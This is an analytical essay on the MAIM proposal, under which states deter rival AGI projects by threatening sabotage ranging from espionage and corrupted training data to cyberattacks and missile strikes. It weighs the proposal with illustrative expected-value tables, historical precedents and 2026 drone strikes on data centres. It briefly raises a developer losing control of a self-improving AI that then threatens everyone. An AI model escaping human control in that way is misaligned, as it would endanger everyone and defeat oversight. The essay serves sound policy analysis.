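A developer should also be careful about relying on its lead, because it may not know whether someone has already stolen the weights. If it plans four months of safety tests on the assumption that nobody else has the system, a rival with an undetected stolen copy could be using it throughout those months without doing any tests. Publishing the weights would not solve this, since every rival would then have a copy. And if strong defences led a rival state to expect that it could not steal the weights, or could not steal them soon enough, it would have more reason to try to stop the developer from using its AGI at all.

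## The proposal to deter AGI projects by sabotage

A state that can neither get access to an AGI nor steal it could still try to break it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will do this if a rival comes close to dominating them with AI, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data, when the paper came out.

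*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A developer with AGI could pursue it by setting thousands of copies to work designing better AI with no people involved, which the paper calls an intelligence recursion. If the developer kept control of the result, its government might soon have weapons that nobody could resist. If the developer lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. A rival state would be in danger either way, so it wouldn't need to decide which outcome was more likely.

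Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt advanced AI and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. David Abecassis recalls this proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky wanted to enforce a treaty, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten each other's projects without one.

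### From spying to missile strikes

An attacker would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building and where. It could then sabotage the project covertly. For example, an insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade the training so that the finished model was disappointing. If that failed, the attacker could openly use cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. At each stage, the developer's government could end the attacks by backing down.

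*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical strikes as a last resort and denies that it advocates attacking anyone. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists harsher possible steps, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the milder ones before it.

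Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat could be stable under certain conditions. They say states should tell each other which projects they would attack, and learn to distinguish those projects from ordinary AI services. States should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They should also develop better cyberattacks, which would make missiles less necessary, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres. Above all, each side's projects have to stay vulnerable, because a state that could protect its own project completely would have no reason to fear sabotage.

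The threat of sabotage deters only those with a large project to lose. A terrorist group that had downloaded an AGI might need only a few rented processors to run it, and might not care about retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore combines deterrence with nonproliferation, modelled on efforts to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It calls for strong protection of model weights and opposes publishing the weights of very capable models, because nobody could take them back.

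*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that under this proposal, the developer's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the project. Delaney accepts this and suggests that people who favour MAIM shouldn't pursue SL5, the level of security meant to stop the most capable states. But a spy who can corrupt a model's weights can probably copy them too, so a developer open to sabotage would also be open to theft. If the developer did reach SL5, its rivals would lose the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally supports deterrence, warns that only missile threats would then remain and that this would be dangerously unstable.

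### When would a rival attack?

A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. All the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a rival state would lose 10 units of security and wealth for each month of the holder's lead, or 100 units if the lead were ten months. The rival is 60% certain that the project will really produce such a lead. An attack would have a 50% chance of stopping it, and would cost the rival 20 units, including the expected retaliation. The rival attacks if:

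certainty × chance of success × loss > cost of attack and retaliation

Here the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, which is more than 20, so the rival attacks. The table shows cases with different assumptions.

| Situation | Certainty | Chance of success | Holder's lead | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 10 months | 30 | 20 | Yes |
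| Better-defended project | 60% | 30% | 10 months | 18 | 20 | No |
| Shorter lead | 60% | 50% | 4 months | 12 | 20 | No |
| Poorer intelligence | 35% | 50% | 10 months | 17.5 | 20 | No |
| Cheap cyberattack | 60% | 20% | 10 months | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Missile strike | 60% | 70% | 10 months | 42 | 60 | No |
| Missile strike, rival almost sure | 95% | 70% | 10 months | 66.5 | 60 | Yes |

A leading developer should expect covert sabotage well before anyone considers bombing it. A cheap cyberattack can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but a missile strike makes sense only if a state is nearly sure of the danger.

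The assumption that each month of lead does the same damage is convenient but doubtful. If the AGI were improving itself rapidly, a four-month lead might be as frightening as a ten-month lead is here. A defender of MAIM makes this point in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The same commenter says that stealing the weights is arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may also be the better option for the rival, which would get a working system and be less likely to start a war.

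### Would publishing the weights remove the motive?

If the developer published its AGI, the rival would have the same model that day. Delaney thinks a state that expects to stay close behind has little reason to attack, so publication should make an attack less likely, especially by a rival that owns many chips.

Publishing the weights wouldn't make the two sides equal, however. The developer would keep its data centres, and Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might leave China uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States. The developer could also use its data centres to train a successor and keep it private. Copies of the published model would survive an attack on the developer, but the data centres would still be worth attacking.

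Publication would also remove much of the rival's doubt, because the rival could test the AGI on its own computers. Suppose the rival would lose 50 units instead of 100 from the developer's remaining advantage, but its certainty rises from 60% to 95%. With the other numbers from the starting case, an attack would avoid an expected loss of about 24 units, which is still more than the 20 units the rival would lose by attacking. The rival would hold back only if its loss from the remaining advantage were less than about 42 units. To keep the loss that low, the developer might have to publish every successor as soon as it was ready, and persuade the rival that it was doing so.

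A state that feared losing control of AI, and not just domination by a rival, would find publication worse than secrecy. Bombing the developer after the release would achieve little because other people would have copies, so the state would have an extra reason to attack before it. Announcing a publication date weeks in advance might provoke the sabotage that the developer hoped to avoid.

The holder's government could instead promise not to use the AGI against other states. Delaney considers a version in which the United States trains its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without that rule. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. Even if it did, a rival would worry that whoever held the weights could retrain the AI to drop the rule.

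### What would count as crossing the line?

Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of a weapon. Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no such event. A country can make its models slightly better and its data centres slightly larger every month, and no single step will seem to justify a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is a usable line: a state crosses it when a huge fleet of AIs works on the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They add that deterrence often works without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, which seems right given how much the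 definitions differ. A company could therefore announce AGI without crossing the line, then cross it later by putting the system in charge of its research.

Foreign spies might easily miss that decision. MIRI points out that the same abilities let a model write ordinary software and do AI research, so a developer could switch from one to the other without building anything new. By then there might be very little time to respond. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres. Satellites and customs records could help governments monitor this, but a line that early would delay many of AI's benefits. Amodei's proposed legal wait, 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to improve AI, would create a clear line with less delay to those benefits. Foreign governments would still need a way to check that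 the developer was waiting.

### Can states see enough to make the threat work?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better methods can replace some of them. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it needed much less infrastructure than they expected. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new training method that put China ahead. Each side would know that the other could make such mistakes, which would tempt both to attack first.

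Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Spying is a poor substitute for inspections because a developer that catches a foreign agent can't tell whether the agent came to check on its progress, steal its methods or prepare an attack.

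Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that rival states would spy, misjudge each other and panic even if no one had written about MAIM, so it would be better to have agreed steps and regular talks. Talks would surely help, but it's less clear that openly threatening to attack would, since leaders who had promised to act on a certain sign might feel bound to do so even if the evidence was weak. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

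### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already sabotage AGI projects. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr and colleagues doubt that states have this ability, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

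Both could be right about different stages of a project. While an AGI is in training, the developer may depend on a few enormous sites, which makes the project vulnerable. After training, the weights can run anywhere with enough suitable chips, so an attacker would have to destroy a large part of a country's computing power, including machines that hospitals and banks use. The rival therefore has the best chance of stopping the project before it can be sure the project will work.

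Even during training, sabotage may only cause a delay. MIRI notes that a developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In exercises that Abecassis took part in, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. In the starting case of the illustration, an attack that delayed the project by three months at best would avoid an expected loss of only 9 units instead of 30, and wouldn't be worth its cost.

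In *AI 2027* (2025), a similar scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, Chinese spies steal the weights of the leading American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, and American officials later consider physical strikes on Chinese data centres. It illustrates one way theft could lead to sabotage and then to the brink of war, but it is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

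Even if sabotage could stop a project, the threat of it might not deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND group that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. If it continues, it may keep the project, because the attack might fail. But a state that gives up can still use its data centres for other work, which the objection leaves out. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the race. The developer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the most provocative methods, such as fully automated AI research. This is more modest than the original claim that no state would dare to try for a monopoly.

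### Escalation and speed

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project risks a war. Wildeford and Delaney think the American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons might cover an attack on an AI project. China's leaders might accept American dominance rather than take that risk, particularly if they weren't sure the attack would work.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival start with a minor cyberattack, which shows that it is serious and leaves time to negotiate before anyone fires a missile. But escalating gradually takes months, and the developer may reach superintelligence sooner. According to MIRI, some people find it plausible that an intelligence recursion would move too fast for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it took six weeks, a rival would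 have to skip the milder steps that make the proposal relatively safe.

Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others. Its military benefits would take years to appear because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. No rival would then face a moment when it had to attack or submit, so on this view MAIM is unnecessary. MAIM therefore fits best if AI improves fast enough to frighten other states but slowly enough for them to respond.

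Delaney estimates how likely the whole sequence is, using the example of an American project and a Chinese attacker. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence. The same figures give a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that anyone who counts on MAIM for stability should take that outcome almost as seriously as success.

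### What the nuclear precedents suggest

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and how American officials later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. Both cases show that serious people consider attacking when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. But in both, the proposed attacker already had the bomb and the target didn't, whereas MAIM mainly concerns attacks on the leader. The Soviet Union, which was in the position of MAIM's attacker, stole the designs and built its own bomb instead of striking American bomb factories.

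In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq that was nearly ready to operate. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down or pushed it to try harder. An AI developer that lost a data centre might likewise continue at smaller, hidden sites, and its government would probably give it more support.

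Iraq also couldn't do much to retaliate against Israel. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons either. The countries most likely to build the first AGI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Neither the attack on Osirak nor those on Iran show that a state would accept the risk of attacking a nuclear power.

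### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026, Iran attacked American companies' data centres. The day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, it sent swarms of drones against targets in the Gulf, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

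In September, Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

No public evidence shows that Iran wanted to slow AI development. The sites provided general computing for banks, companies and others. PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster, calls the strikes retaliation for the American and Israeli attacks in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). The strikes came during an existing war, so they are weak evidence that a state would start one over AI. But a war that began for another reason could make attacks on AI projects more likely. Delaney says that Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries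 were already fighting over Taiwan.

The strikes are much better evidence that data centres are easy to damage. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but can't stop a drone. According to The Wall Street Journal, AI data centres would be easier targets because they tend to be far larger than the sites Iran hit. They also cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Officials in the UAE have since discussed building data centres underground and placing anti-drone systems near them. But a site in the middle of the United States would be much harder to reach than one within 200 miles of Iran.

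The attacks also support critics who doubt that strikes would stop a project. AP described the disruption as local and limited, and Amazon told customers to move their workloads to other regions. A developer with copies of its AGI in several countries could do the same if it had enough spare chips. It would lose computing power, but the attacker would have to find and hit the other sites too.

### Threats or resilience

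RAND researchers have since proposed protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and hide, disperse and defend its own AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It draws on the Cold War, which became more stable as each side made sure it could survive an attack and strike back.

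Hendrycks and Khoja consider heavy protection dangerous because MAIM works only while each side can disable the other's project. They expect a secretive, heavily defended race to cause panic. Mazarr's approach is better if a lead in AI brings only gradual and uneven advantages, because a rival could then wait without losing much. If a few months with the only AGI could decide who dominates the world, a promise not to attack would offer very little assurance, and the rival might strike while the defences were still being built.

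A developer has to prepare before it knows which of these is true. If it starts moving its computers underground a year before it expects to have AGI, a rival can't easily tell whether the developer is guarding against drones and thieves or getting ready for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state kept hardening its project while ignoring warnings and refusing to negotiate, others would have ample proof of its hostile intentions. The developer could reduce that suspicion by letting foreign inspectors in, but the inspectors would learn where the computers were and how to attack them.
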